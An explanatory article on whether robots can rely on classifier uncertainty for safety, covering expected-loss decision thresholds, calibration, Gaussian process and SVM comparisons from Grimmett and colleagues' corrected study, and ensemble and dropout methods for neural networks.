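# Can a robot rely on its classifier's own uncertainty to stay safe?

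## What does it mean for a classifier to know when it does not know?

A robot that works among people, such as a driverless car, turns measurements from cameras and other sensors into movements. To do this, it usually relies on a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of a fixed set of classes ("pedestrian", "clear road") and gives each class a probability. Engineers fit the program to training data, which consists of examples that people have already labelled, instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program then labels new images by what they share with those examples.

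No training set covers everything a robot will meet. Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, give the example of a parked car that looks quite different when the weather or the time of day changes. An input unlike the training data is called unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). They propose choosing classifiers whose uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, so that the robot can do something cautious instead of acting on a bad label. This rise in uncertainty is all that "knowing when it does not know" means here, and it does not imply self-awareness.

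### A car that can stop or go

In the simplest version of the problem, also theirs, a car can either stop or go, and there may or may not be something in its way. The classifier outputs p, the probability that something is in the way. Let the penalty be 1 for a needless stop, r for a collision, and 0 for a correct choice.

The expected loss of an action is its average cost over many cases with the same p. Stopping is a mistake only when the road is clear, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Going is a mistake only when the road is blocked, so its expected loss is r × p. The car should take the cheaper action, which means stopping whenever r × p is larger than 1 − p, or, rearranged:

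stop when p > 1/(1 + r)

When the two errors are equally bad (r = 1), the threshold is 0.5. With r = 3 it falls to 0.25. With r = 100,000, which is closer to how most people would weigh a struck pedestrian against a short delay, it is about 0.00001, and the car may proceed only if the classifier gives an obstacle a lower probability than that. In an emergency braking system that assists a human driver, a needless full stop is the worse error, so r is below 1 and the threshold is above 0.5. Grimmett and colleagues advise engineers to specify how bad each error is and calculate the threshold from that, because this is usually easier to quantify than a probability cut-off.

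Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the classifier's best guess is "clear". If p is 0.4, the car stops anyway, even at r = 3, so the mistake does no harm. If p is 0.000001, the car drives on and hits the pedestrian even at r = 100,000, because going has an expected loss of 0.1 and stopping has one of almost 1. Grimmett, Paul and colleagues used this argument to bring the idea into robotics in 2013. Their paper, *Knowing When We Don't Know*, argued that an overconfident estimate often leads to the wrong decision, however heavily the engineers penalize the error. The engineers could raise r past a million, but the car would then stop for every clear road that gets the same p, as well as for this pedestrian.

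Wulfmeier (2018), in *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, argues that a confident mistake can do much more harm than an uncertain prediction, because a robot can respond to uncertainty by acting conservatively or collecting more data.

### Turning uncertainty into a number

An uncertainty score is a single number, computed for each input, that is meant to be higher when the output is less trustworthy. A common one is normalised entropy:

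H = −Σ p(c) log_C p(c)

The sum runs over the classes c, and C is the number of classes. Taking the logarithm to base C makes the score range from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, a top probability of 0.5 gives H = 1, 0.9 gives 0.47, and 0.99 gives 0.08, so H falls slowly at first and is still nearly half its maximum at 90% confidence.

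Entropy measures how unsure the classifier is, not how much danger the robot is in. "99% blocked" and "99% clear" have the same entropy, and telling which is riskier requires knowing how bad each possible mistake would be. Entropy is also computed only from the classifier's probabilities, so errors in those probabilities affect it too.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Engineers usually choose between classifiers by accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the classifier reports). None of these measures confidence. An invented example shows how much they can leave out. Two classifiers, A and B, each label 1,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. Each reports a pedestrian whenever p exceeds 0.5.

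| p(pedestrian) | A: scenes with / without a pedestrian | B: scenes with / without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999999 | 75 / 0 | 90 / 10 |
| 0.6 | 15 / 10 | none |
| 0.4 | 10 / 15 | none |
| 0.000001 | 0 / 875 | 10 / 890 |

Classifiers A and B both find 90 pedestrians, miss 10 and report 10 that are not there, so both have 98% accuracy, 90% precision and 90% recall. With r = 100,000, the stop-or-go car using A stops for all 100 pedestrians and makes 25 needless stops. Using B, it makes only 10 needless stops but hits ten people. No value of r fixes this, because B gives the ten pedestrians it misses exactly the same p as 890 clear roads, so the car must either stop in all 900 cases or drive on in all of them.

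Grimmett and colleagues call a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and highly uncertain whenever it is wrong. They suggest that it could be worth giving up some accuracy to get this property in safety-critical work.

### Why good calibration is not enough

B's fault barely shows up as poor calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A's error is practically zero. B's confidence is always 99.9999% and it is right 98% of the time, so its error is about 0.02.

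That calibration error would pass for a good result. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports 0.016 for ConvNeXt, a modern image network, on ordinary photographs, even after a correction designed to improve its calibration. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves more generally that one or a few confident errors can leave the calibration error low and the risk unbounded.

Replacing every one of B's confidences with 98% would reduce its calibration error to zero. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists this as a degenerate case, since a constant confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. The car would use p = 0.02 for every scene labelled "clear", and at r = 100,000 it would never move. Because calibration is measured over a whole set of answers, even zero calibration error doesn't ensure that the confidence in a single answer is useful for a safety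 decision.

The average can hide the errors that matter most. *FALCON-Discover* (2026) reports a search for confidently wrong answers in seven tabular datasets. In the cases where its own search method did best, ranking answers by the classifier's raw confidence found few of these errors.

Calibration still matters. If a classifier's probabilities matched the frequencies among the inputs the robot will meet, the losses estimated under the expected-loss rule would at least be correct on average. But engineers measure calibration on the data they have, which may differ from those inputs.

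Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw scores by one constant fitted on familiar examples, can fail on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues found that it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. They then degraded the photographs with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. For another network, EVA, the correction increased the calibration error at the two most severe levels, by 0.018 and 0.034. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite image classifiers, the constant was fitted on clear images, which hold no information about clouds, and the correction left the error under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 against 0.400.

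Hekler and colleagues found that newer networks were underconfident on familiar photographs, and that their calibration error fell as the photographs got worse. This happened because degraded images push confidence up relative to accuracy, which happened to offset the initial underconfidence. Two errors that cancel are a poor basis for a safety system, and when the researchers adapted such networks to images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error.

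Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes of scanner, place or population. Starting from a large pretrained network improved calibration, and so did combining several models. On several tasks, though, the methods that improved calibration on changed data made it worse on familiar data. An engineer therefore can't infer from good calibration on familiar data how a classifier will behave on unfamiliar data. Finding out requires a separate test on data that differ in the way the robot's surroundings will differ.

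### Two kinds of uncertainty

Part of the reason is how classifiers divide up probability. Valdenegro-Toro explains that ordinary training makes a closed-set assumption, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs treats the world as containing nothing else. Given a photograph of a horse, it must still divide a total probability of 1 between "cat" and "dog", and the split need not be even.

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as a smudge at dusk that might be a person or a post, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data about a kind of case, such as the first horse-drawn carriage a car encounters, and more data could remove it. A robot needs warning of both, but *Position* (2026) quotes a judgement that the entropy of a network's output probabilities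 reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. An entropy score can therefore rise as it should for a blurred pedestrian but stay low for the carriage.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the textbook version. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way view contains contradictions, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that one of them is real. His construction has two regions, and all the training data come from the first, where the labels are coin flips. In the second region, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first. The uncertainty about this bit is epistemic by any sensible standard. A single example from the second region would remove it, but no number of further examples from the first would reduce it.

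For a robot on a fixed route, another year of logs from the same streets may do nothing to reduce its uncertainty about a street it has never used.

### Measuring an alarm

To use an uncertainty score, the robot needs an alarm threshold, the score above which it stops acting on the classifier's output. A false alarm occurs when the score exceeds the threshold on an input that the classifier would have handled correctly. A missed alarm occurs when the classifier's output is wrong but the robot acts on it because the score stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, so reducing both requires a better score.

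Published comparisons of scores mostly use two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar (or failing) case above a random normal one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If we use entropy to separate the two invented classifiers' wrong answers from their right ones, A gets an AUROC of 0.98 and B gets 0.5, because B's entropy is the same on every scene. Recalibration would not raise B's AUROC because, as *Beyond ECE* notes, any correction that preserves the order of the confidences leaves this kind of measure unchanged.

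FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold, set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, so lower is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, defines it this way but warns that some studies instead set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs rejected. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

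Neither measure was designed for robots. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs raises a false alarm on the other 5%, or about one every two seconds for a camera that delivers ten images a second. Both measures also cover only objects that have an uncertainty score. Many robots use an object detector, which has to find an object before classifying it. If the detector misses an unfamiliar object, that object gets no score, and *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR@95 cannot register the miss.

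### The chain from score to safety

An uncertainty score can keep a robot safe only if three conditions hold. The score must rise when the classifier is wrong, including on inputs that nobody thought to collect. A good AUROC is evidence only for this first condition. The threshold must be low enough to catch the rise in the score but high enough that the robot still gets its work done. The fallback, meaning whatever the robot does after an alarm, must itself be safe. The stop-or-go example gave stopping a penalty of one unit and assumed that it hurts no one, which is reasonable on an empty side street but doubtful in the fast lane of a motorway.

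The whole chain also has to keep working over time. Suppose it stops 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous misreadings, each independent of the others. The robot will almost certainly handle the first ten without a failure, but the chance that it handles a thousand without one is only about 37%, even if the failure rate stays constant while seasons, streets and sensors change.

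## Did the classifiers first singled out as introspective make safer decisions?

Grimmett and colleagues tested which common types of classifier are introspective, meaning uncertain when they are wrong, and whether a car using them would make fewer serious mistakes. In 2016 they reported that the more introspective classifiers also led to better decisions. They later found that they had calibrated some of the classifiers incorrectly, and attached a correction to the paper. In the corrected results, the classifiers still differed in how confident they were when wrong, but the more introspective ones no longer consistently led to better decisions.

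### One boundary or many

Their hypothesis concerns what a classifier does with its training data. Picture each image as a point in space, with stop signs in one cluster and some other sign in another. Training amounts to drawing a boundary between the clusters, and many different boundaries would separate the same examples. Some types of classifier choose the best boundary and discard the rest. Others keep every model m that is plausible given the training data D, and average the predictions, weighting each model by its plausibility:

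p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | m, x) p(m | D)

Here x is the new input and y is its class. The plausible boundaries lie close together near the training data, because they all have to separate the same examples. Further away they spread apart, so a new point can be on different sides of different boundaries. Suppose four equally plausible boundaries give an unfamiliar sign probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 of being a stop sign. A classifier that kept only the first boundary would be 99% confident, while averaging all four gives 0.5.

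Grimmett and colleagues proposed this in 2013 as the source of introspection. Choosing one best model makes sense if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. But a robot that works for years in a changing place routinely encounters inputs that don't, and the model that was best in training may then be unreliable.

### How each classifier arrives at a probability

The support vector machine (SVM) keeps a single boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For a new input it calculates a score:

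f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training examples. Each yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's class, b is a constant, and the weight αᵢ is nonzero only for the few examples that determine the boundary. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. The researchers used two kernels. The linear kernel multiplies the two inputs feature by feature and adds the results. The squared exponential kernel is exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l sets the scale, so similarity falls toward zero as they move apart. Classifiers with this second kernel are called "non-linear" below.

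The score f is a signed distance from the boundary. To turn it into a probability, engineers commonly use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples held back from training:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A f(x) + B))

This formula does not make p return to 0.5 far from the data. With the linear kernel, f keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary, so the classifier becomes more confident as the input gets further from the training data. With the squared exponential kernel, every similarity drops to zero far from the data, so f approaches b and p approaches a constant that may not be near 0.5.

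LogitBoost trains 500 small classifiers in sequence, each time giving more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. It adds their outputs into one score and applies the same curve, with A fixed at −2 and B at 0. It still counts as a single-boundary method because the classifiers correct one another's errors instead of being alternative explanations of the data.

A random forest comes closer to averaging. It trains 500 decision trees separately, each on the whole problem but with a different random part of the examples and features, and p is the share of trees that vote for a class. But every vote counts equally, whereas full averaging would weight the trees by how plausible they are.

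The Gaussian process classifier (GPC) does the averaging in full. It starts with a probability distribution over functions f, whose shape depends on the kernel, and narrows that distribution using the training data. For a new input it therefore has a range of possible scores, which the software approximates by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². It converts every possible score to a probability and averages the results. If the S-shaped curve is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the average is

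p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

A mean score of 2 with no variance gives p = 0.98, while the same mean with a variance of 8 gives p = 0.75. Disagreement among the possible functions therefore moves the probability closer to 0.5.

Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that, in the two-class case, μ goes to 0 and p goes to 0.5 far from the data, as the kernel similarity between a new input and all the training examples shrinks to zero. They also trained a GPC on handwritten 0s and 1s, using features from a small neural network, and it became uncertain on artificial images that exaggerated the difference between the two digits.

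The proof doesn't apply to a GPC with a linear kernel, because linear similarity does not decrease with distance. As distance grows, the mean and the spread of the scores grow together, so p levels off short of certainty instead of returning to 0.5.

Gaussian processes need a lot of computation because they compare every pair of training examples, which takes a table of 100 million entries for 10,000 examples. The informative vector machine (IVM) does the same averaging with a subset of the examples. It adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about f. Grimmett and colleagues limited the subset to 40% of the training set.

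### Five road signs the classifiers had never seen

For the first test in the 2016 paper, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers on 200 images of German stop signs and 200 of signs that prohibit lorries. On 400 further images of the same two signs, all seven were confident and had perfect precision and recall, the usual measures of performance.

The researchers then showed the classifiers five signs that were in neither class: roadworks ahead, keep left, yield, right ahead and a 70 km/h speed limit. Every answer had to be wrong, so an introspective classifier should have had a normalised entropy close to 1. They repeated the test forty times with new samples and features. The table gives the lowest and highest mean entropy across the five signs.

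| Classifier | Boundaries used | Lowest mean entropy | Highest mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative vector machine | All plausible | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Non-linear GPC | All plausible | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Linear GPC | All plausible | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 500 samples | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Non-linear SVM | One | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Linear SVM | One | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LogitBoost | One | 0.01 | 0.06 |

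LogitBoost failed completely. Its entropy of 0.06 corresponds to more than 99% confidence that, for example, a yield sign is a stop sign. The non-linear SVM gave nearly the same entropy to every image of a given unseen sign, as we would expect if its probability settles at a constant far from the training data.

The Gaussian process family did best, but its entropy fell as low as 0.54. For two classes, that corresponds to a top probability of about 88%, which is still fairly confident. Uncertainty was lowest on the speed limit sign, which the researchers attributed to its resemblance to the lorry sign.

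The advantage was less consistent in the 2013 version of the test, for which Grimmett and colleagues trained five classifiers on 800 signs. On one unseen sign, the non-linear GPC had a mean entropy of only 0.26, the same as the non-linear SVM, and the linear GPC had 0.16. The linear SVM reached about 0.64 on two other signs. Averaging over models raised uncertainty in most of these comparisons, but a GPC could still misclassify an unseen sign with high confidence.

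### Unfamiliar to whom?

A GPC is uncertain about inputs that its kernel places far from the training data. Grimmett and colleagues asked how anyone could guarantee that a new class would be far away, and answered, "In truth, we cannot." An engineer chooses and tunes the kernel to separate the classes in the training set, and can only hope that it also separates unseen classes from them. Grimmett and colleagues even questioned whether distance in kernel space is a sane measure of uncertainty at all. Liu and colleagues make their proof conditional on the kernel placing unfamiliar inputs far from the training data, because a classifier whose kernel overstates similarity will miss them.

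Model averaging is not enough by itself to warn a robot about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a counterexample in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose that only two models are possible, g and h, and that they disagree on every input. Once a few training examples show that g is right, the average consists of g alone, and no uncertainty about the choice of model remains, even on inputs that look nothing like the examples. Averaging produces a warning only if the plausible models still disagree on inputs unlike the training data, which depends on the assumptions made before training. With a squared exponential kernel, D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is close to what a robot needs, but other kernels behave differently.

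They also argue that a good warning can conflict with good predictions. In one experiment, they fitted data that followed a repeating wave. A kernel that assumed repetition had about half the test error of the squared exponential kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data ended, because it used the assumption to continue the wave. Robot engineers want a classifier trained only on dry streets to recognise a pedestrian in snow, which requires confidence on inputs unlike the training data, but they also want it to be uncertain when such confidence would be misplaced.

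### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A robot usually has to pick out one kind of object from everything else in view, and seldom has to choose between just two signs. Grimmett and colleagues tested this kind of detection on traffic lights in Paris, on pedestrians, and on cars in a German city.

| Test | Training images with / without the object | Test images with / without the object |
|---|---|---|
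| Traffic lights | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 |
| Pedestrians | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 |
| Cars | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 |

The researchers deliberately kept the training sets small so that they would have enough confident errors to study. Larger sets would have made these errors rarer but not eliminated them. But the classifiers were lightly trained and used hand-designed image features, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a modern car.

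Accuracy again gave little reason to prefer one leading classifier over another. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the IVM and the non-linear SVM scored 0.954 and 0.956 on traffic lights, 0.911 and 0.912 on pedestrians, and 0.790 each on cars. The SVMs and LogitBoost were generally more confident than the Gaussian process family, both when they were right and when they were wrong. A robot that set aside every answer above some entropy threshold would therefore have acted on fewer mistakes with a Gaussian process, but it would also have set aside more correct answers. The researchers thought this trade-off was worthwhile.

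Unlike the other classifiers, the random forest rarely gave probabilities far from 0.5, whether it was right or wrong. At a cut-off of 0.5 it found only 60% of the pedestrians and 55% of the cars, although most of its detections were correct. Grimmett and colleagues called it "perhaps introspective", but less useful than a classifier that can also be confident when it is right.

### Ten million to one

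In the last experiment, the researchers applied the expected-loss rule to the classifiers' probabilities to decide whether the car should stop or go. They raised r, the penalty for missing an object, from 1 to 10 million and added up the resulting losses.

At the top of this range, the car may proceed only if the classifier gives an obstacle a probability below about 0.0000001. One miss then carries the same penalty as 10 million needless stops, which is 2,000 for each of the 5,000 car-free images. The comparison there depends on whether a classifier makes even one mistake with extreme confidence.

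In the original results, the SVMs incurred large penalties this way. Grimmett and colleagues concluded that model-averaging classifiers make better decisions than single-boundary ones and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents, despite their lower F1 scores.

The correction withdrew this conclusion. The software that fitted the SVMs' probability curves searched within limits that were too tight, so the SVMs never returned a probability between roughly 0.000001 and 0.0025. Some values that belonged in this gap ended up below it. For example, an SVM could give a pedestrian a probability below 0.000001 when it should have given p = 0.001. At r = 100,000, the correct value is well above the stopping threshold, so the car would have stopped. With the faulty value, the car would drive on and the SVM's total penalty would rise by 100,000.

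One clue in the graphs was that the number of correct decisions the SVMs made stayed flat over long stretches as r increased. A classifier with no probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.0025 makes the same decisions for every threshold in that gap, and so for every r from about 400 to about a million. Over that range, the engineers could multiply the penalty for hitting someone by 2,500 without making the car more cautious.

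After the repair, both SVMs improved, the non-linear one more than the linear one. On traffic lights, the linear SVM still performed worse than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before. On cars, the linear SVM did as badly as before, and the researchers' additional runs for the correction revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear GPC as well. The researchers concluded that none of the real classifiers could consistently avoid catastrophic outcomes on all three data sets. The random forest avoided severe errors, but only by being uncertain about everything.

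The forest is cautious at high penalties partly because its probabilities are shares of its trees' votes. With 500 trees, the smallest probability above zero it can give is 1/500, or 0.002. Once r passes 499, a single dissenting vote is enough to stop the car, and raising r further makes no difference.

On the road signs, Grimmett and colleagues still found the Gaussian process classifiers slightly more introspective than the SVMs, as measured by how confident the errors were, but they now judged that this made no tangible difference to decisions. They suggested calibration and the choice of kernel as possible reasons, but the experiment had not controlled for either.

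The choice of measure is probably part of the explanation too. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 have entropies of about 0.01 and 0.0002, which look the same on a scale from 0 to 1, but a car with r = 10,000 should stop at the first probability and go at the second. A classifier can therefore have high average entropy on unfamiliar signs, and make most of its mistakes near p = 0.5, yet still make a few fatal mistakes at extreme probabilities that neither result describes.

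Tests on 1,000 to 8,000 objects are large enough to compare average entropies, but they can't establish which of two classifiers will make fewer one-in-a-million errors. For example, the linear GPC looked safe on cars at first, but not after the test was repeated more times.

Anyone who reads only the abstract will miss all this, because the journal record for Grimmett and colleagues' paper still carries the original claim that better introspection improves decisions. The publication list on the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Rudolph Triebel* page does mention a corrigendum.

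### Two imaginary classifiers with the same error rate

Although none of the real classifiers settled the matter, the researchers still said that introspection is crucial. They based their argument on two imaginary classifiers that they added in the correction. Both are wrong 25% of the time when the two classes are equally common. The first, called uniform, has the same 25% chance of error whatever probability it gives, so its confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. The second, called optimal, makes mistakes only when the probability it gives is in a band around 0.5.

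The researchers simulated each classifier ten times on 2,000 scenes with an object and 5,000 without, then ran the same decision test. The uniform classifier made catastrophic mistakes much as the real ones had. The optimal classifier's total cost was lower than or equal to the uniform one's at every value of r. Since the two have the same error rate, the difference must come from where the errors fall, so the comparison isolates introspection, which no pair of real classifiers could do.

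This is a demonstration of logic, though, because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. A classifier that never makes a confident mistake can't make a high-loss one under this rule. At high r, its loss levels off at one needless stop for each of the 5,000 clear scenes, which means that the car no longer moves. When the optimal classifier gives an obstacle a probability of, say, 0.1, the scene is always clear, but the expected-loss rule treats the 0.1 as a real 10% chance and stops the car. The classifier's confidence is in the right order but far too low, so at high r the car is as safe and as useless as one that runs on the random forest.

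The researchers also compared the real classifiers with the imaginary pair by measuring what share of each classifier's errors fell within a growing window around p = 0.5. The SVMs and LogitBoost were overconfident even compared with the uniform classifier, while the Gaussian process family and the forest had more of their errors near 0.5. This is the best remaining evidence for the original hypothesis, but it supports only the weaker claim that averaging over models makes mistakes less confident on the whole, not the claim that it makes a robot safe.

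### Choosing what a person should label

Some uses of uncertainty don't depend on one-in-a-million errors. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues used it to decide which images a person should label. Driverless cars often rely on maps that show where the traffic lights are. Because safety depends on these maps, people usually make them by hand, one route at a time. The researchers' classifier went through images from a drive in Paris and picked out the ones it was most uncertain about. A person labelled those, the classifier retrained with the new labels, and the process repeated.

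They first tested whether an introspective classifier chooses more useful images to be labelled. They trained an IVM and a non-linear SVM on the same 400 images, then showed both 1,000 new ones. Each could choose up to 50 for labelling, but only images for which its prediction had an entropy above 0.97, which for two classes means a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. They added each classifier's choices to the original training set and trained a new IVM and a new SVM on each of the two enlarged sets. Over 100 repetitions, both types of classifier did better when trained with the IVM's choices. This is good evidence because it rules out the possibility that the IVM merely picks examples that suit itself. The gain was small in absolute terms, as precision and recall were already at 95% or more.

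A longer test started with 50 traffic lights and 500 patches of background and ran for 11 rounds. The IVM began with a lower F1 than the SVM, had overtaken it by the third round, and stayed ahead. For both classifiers, choosing images by entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Even if the fault behind the correction was present, it could hardly have affected these results, because it concerned probabilities below 0.0025 and the questions were about images with probabilities in the middle of the range.

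Triebel and colleagues also varied how much of the training set the IVM kept. Larger subsets made it more confident, with little change beyond 60%. In the 2016 paper, Grimmett and colleagues note that it became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The sparsest version kept 20% and was tested on 11,000 patches of familiar material. Accepting only its labels with an entropy below 0.5 would have let through about 6,000 correct labels and fewer than ten wrong ones.

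This is an excellent result for a mapping team, but it is less suitable for a robot working alone, which would have to set aside nearly half of what it saw. If there were nine confident errors, for example, about one accepted answer in 670 would be wrong. With a camera supplying ten accepted answers a second, the robot would accept a wrong answer every minute or so on average.

A training set that grows with every question would eventually fill a long-lived robot's memory, so the researchers tried capping it at 550 examples and discarding those that had been least informative in the latest round. Performance did not suffer over the 11 rounds, although they expected this to depend on the data. The data came from one drive through Paris, so the test can't show whether a robot would discard examples in summer that it needs again in winter.

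A badly chosen question does little harm in labelling because it wastes only a few seconds of a person's time. But a traffic light that the classifier confidently mistakes for background never reaches the person, so this way of learning does the least to correct the most serious errors for a robot on the road.

The correction left neural networks for later work, and most robot perception now depends on them. Liu and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process needs its training data for every prediction and works poorly on inputs as large as raw images. Researchers have since tried to combine Gaussian processes with neural networks or to apply the same kind of averaging to the networks themselves. *Trust Your Robots!* (2021) uses sparse Gaussian processes to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*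 (2021) tries to get the same introspective property from networks that average over their own weights. *SPIRIT* (2026), which covers robot arms that share control with a person, still uses Gaussian processes to estimate uncertainty.

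## How do neural networks estimate their own uncertainty?

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fitted weights, adds them up and applies a simple function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer gives every class c a score z(c), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

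p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

The sum runs over all classes k. An ordinary network has one set of weights, just as a support vector machine has one boundary. Its confidence tends to grow as an input moves away from the training data, a fault it shares with linear support vector machines.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that when almost any input is multiplied by a growing number a, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, no unit switches between zero and positive, so every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying the input by a moves it outward along a ray, which can't return to a convex region after leaving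 it. The ray must therefore eventually stay in one region, where the gaps between the class scores, which determine the softmax probabilities, grow in proportion to a.

Suppose two classes have scores of 2a and a. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5 and 0.99995 at a = 10. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because if both scores are divided by 2, the probability still reaches 0.99995, at a = 20 instead of a = 10.

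Pixel values have limits, so a camera image can't move outward forever, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But they also tested ordinary images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the new animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

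The researchers then retrained the network to give every class equal probability when shown random noise. Its confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, but its confidence on photographs of other everyday objects stayed at 0.76. Training on noise did little to lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble its training data, which are the ones a robot is most likely to meet.

### Several networks instead of one

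A deep ensemble is the simplest way to apply model averaging to neural networks. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data but from different random starting weights, and average their predicted probabilities. The networks all fit the training data, but they may disagree on other inputs.

The averaging also gives a way to split the uncertainty in two. Write p̄ for the average probabilities of M networks, pₘ for those of network m, and H for normalised entropy:

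H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + [H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)]

The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The term in brackets is the entropy added by their disagreement. It represents epistemic uncertainty and is always zero for a single network. Suppose an ensemble has two networks and two classes. If both networks give a smudge at dusk a 0.5 probability of being a person, the total is 1 and all of it is aleatoric. If one network gives a horse-drawn carriage a 0.99 probability of being a vehicle and the other gives it 0.01, the average probability is again 0.5 and the total is again 1. But each network has an entropy of only 0.08, so the remaining 0.92 is epistemic.

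An ensemble can signal uncertainty only if its networks disagree. Each member is a ReLU network, which gives some class a probability close to 1 when the input is far from the training data. The ensemble's confidence on such an input is therefore about equal to the share of members that pick the same class. With five members, it is about 0.6 if three agree and about 1 if all five do, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent all five from agreeing.

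Five networks also need five times the computation and memory of one. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for robots, describes the delay from repeated passes as prohibitive in real time. *UfM* (2026) avoids some of this computation in depth estimation by comparing one network's answers across overlapping views as the camera moves. However, if the network makes the same mistake from every angle, the comparison will show no disagreement.

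### One network with parts switched off

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The robot runs the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the results. Each pass behaves like a slightly different network, so the entropy split also applies. Engineers train and store only one network, but the robot still has to make many passes.

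*Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Feng, Durner and colleagues, shows how to do this with less computation. To help a robot recognise household objects from 51 categories, the researchers added three layers near the end of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and used dropout only in that part. The robot could then run most of the network once per image and repeat only the final layers 50 times. They compared this with the original ResNet-50 and with a Laplace approximation, a method that estimates how far the fitted weights could vary. The test images came from a different collection and included some objects from entirely new categories.

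| Method | AUROC for wrong answers | AUROC for new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.750 | 0.664 |
| Dropout | 0.775 | 0.783 |
| Laplace | 0.779 | 0.782 |

Both methods helped much more with new kinds of object than with mistakes on known ones, but they still ranked more than one in five pairs of a new object and a correctly recognised one in the wrong order. Some of the gain may come from the three extra layers, which the original network lacked.

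In a second, cleaner comparison, Feng and colleagues trained a network with dropout to recognise 30 similar-looking industrial parts, then used it with dropout either on or off. The robot combined the network's probabilities with a list of the parts that belonged in each scene. The list raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.6% with dropout off, and from 60.4% to 76.2% with dropout on. It probably helped more with dropout on because context can overturn a wrong answer only if the classifier's confidence in it is not too high.

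The researchers also let the robot use its own most confident answers as labels for further training. The original network supplied about 1,000 labels, of which 93% were right, and the dropout network supplied about 1,600, of which 96% were right. After initial training on synthetic images, the dropout network's accuracy on the parts was 35%, and training on its own labels alone raised it to 54%. This gain is useful for a robot in a new workplace, but 4% of the network's most confident answers were still wrong.

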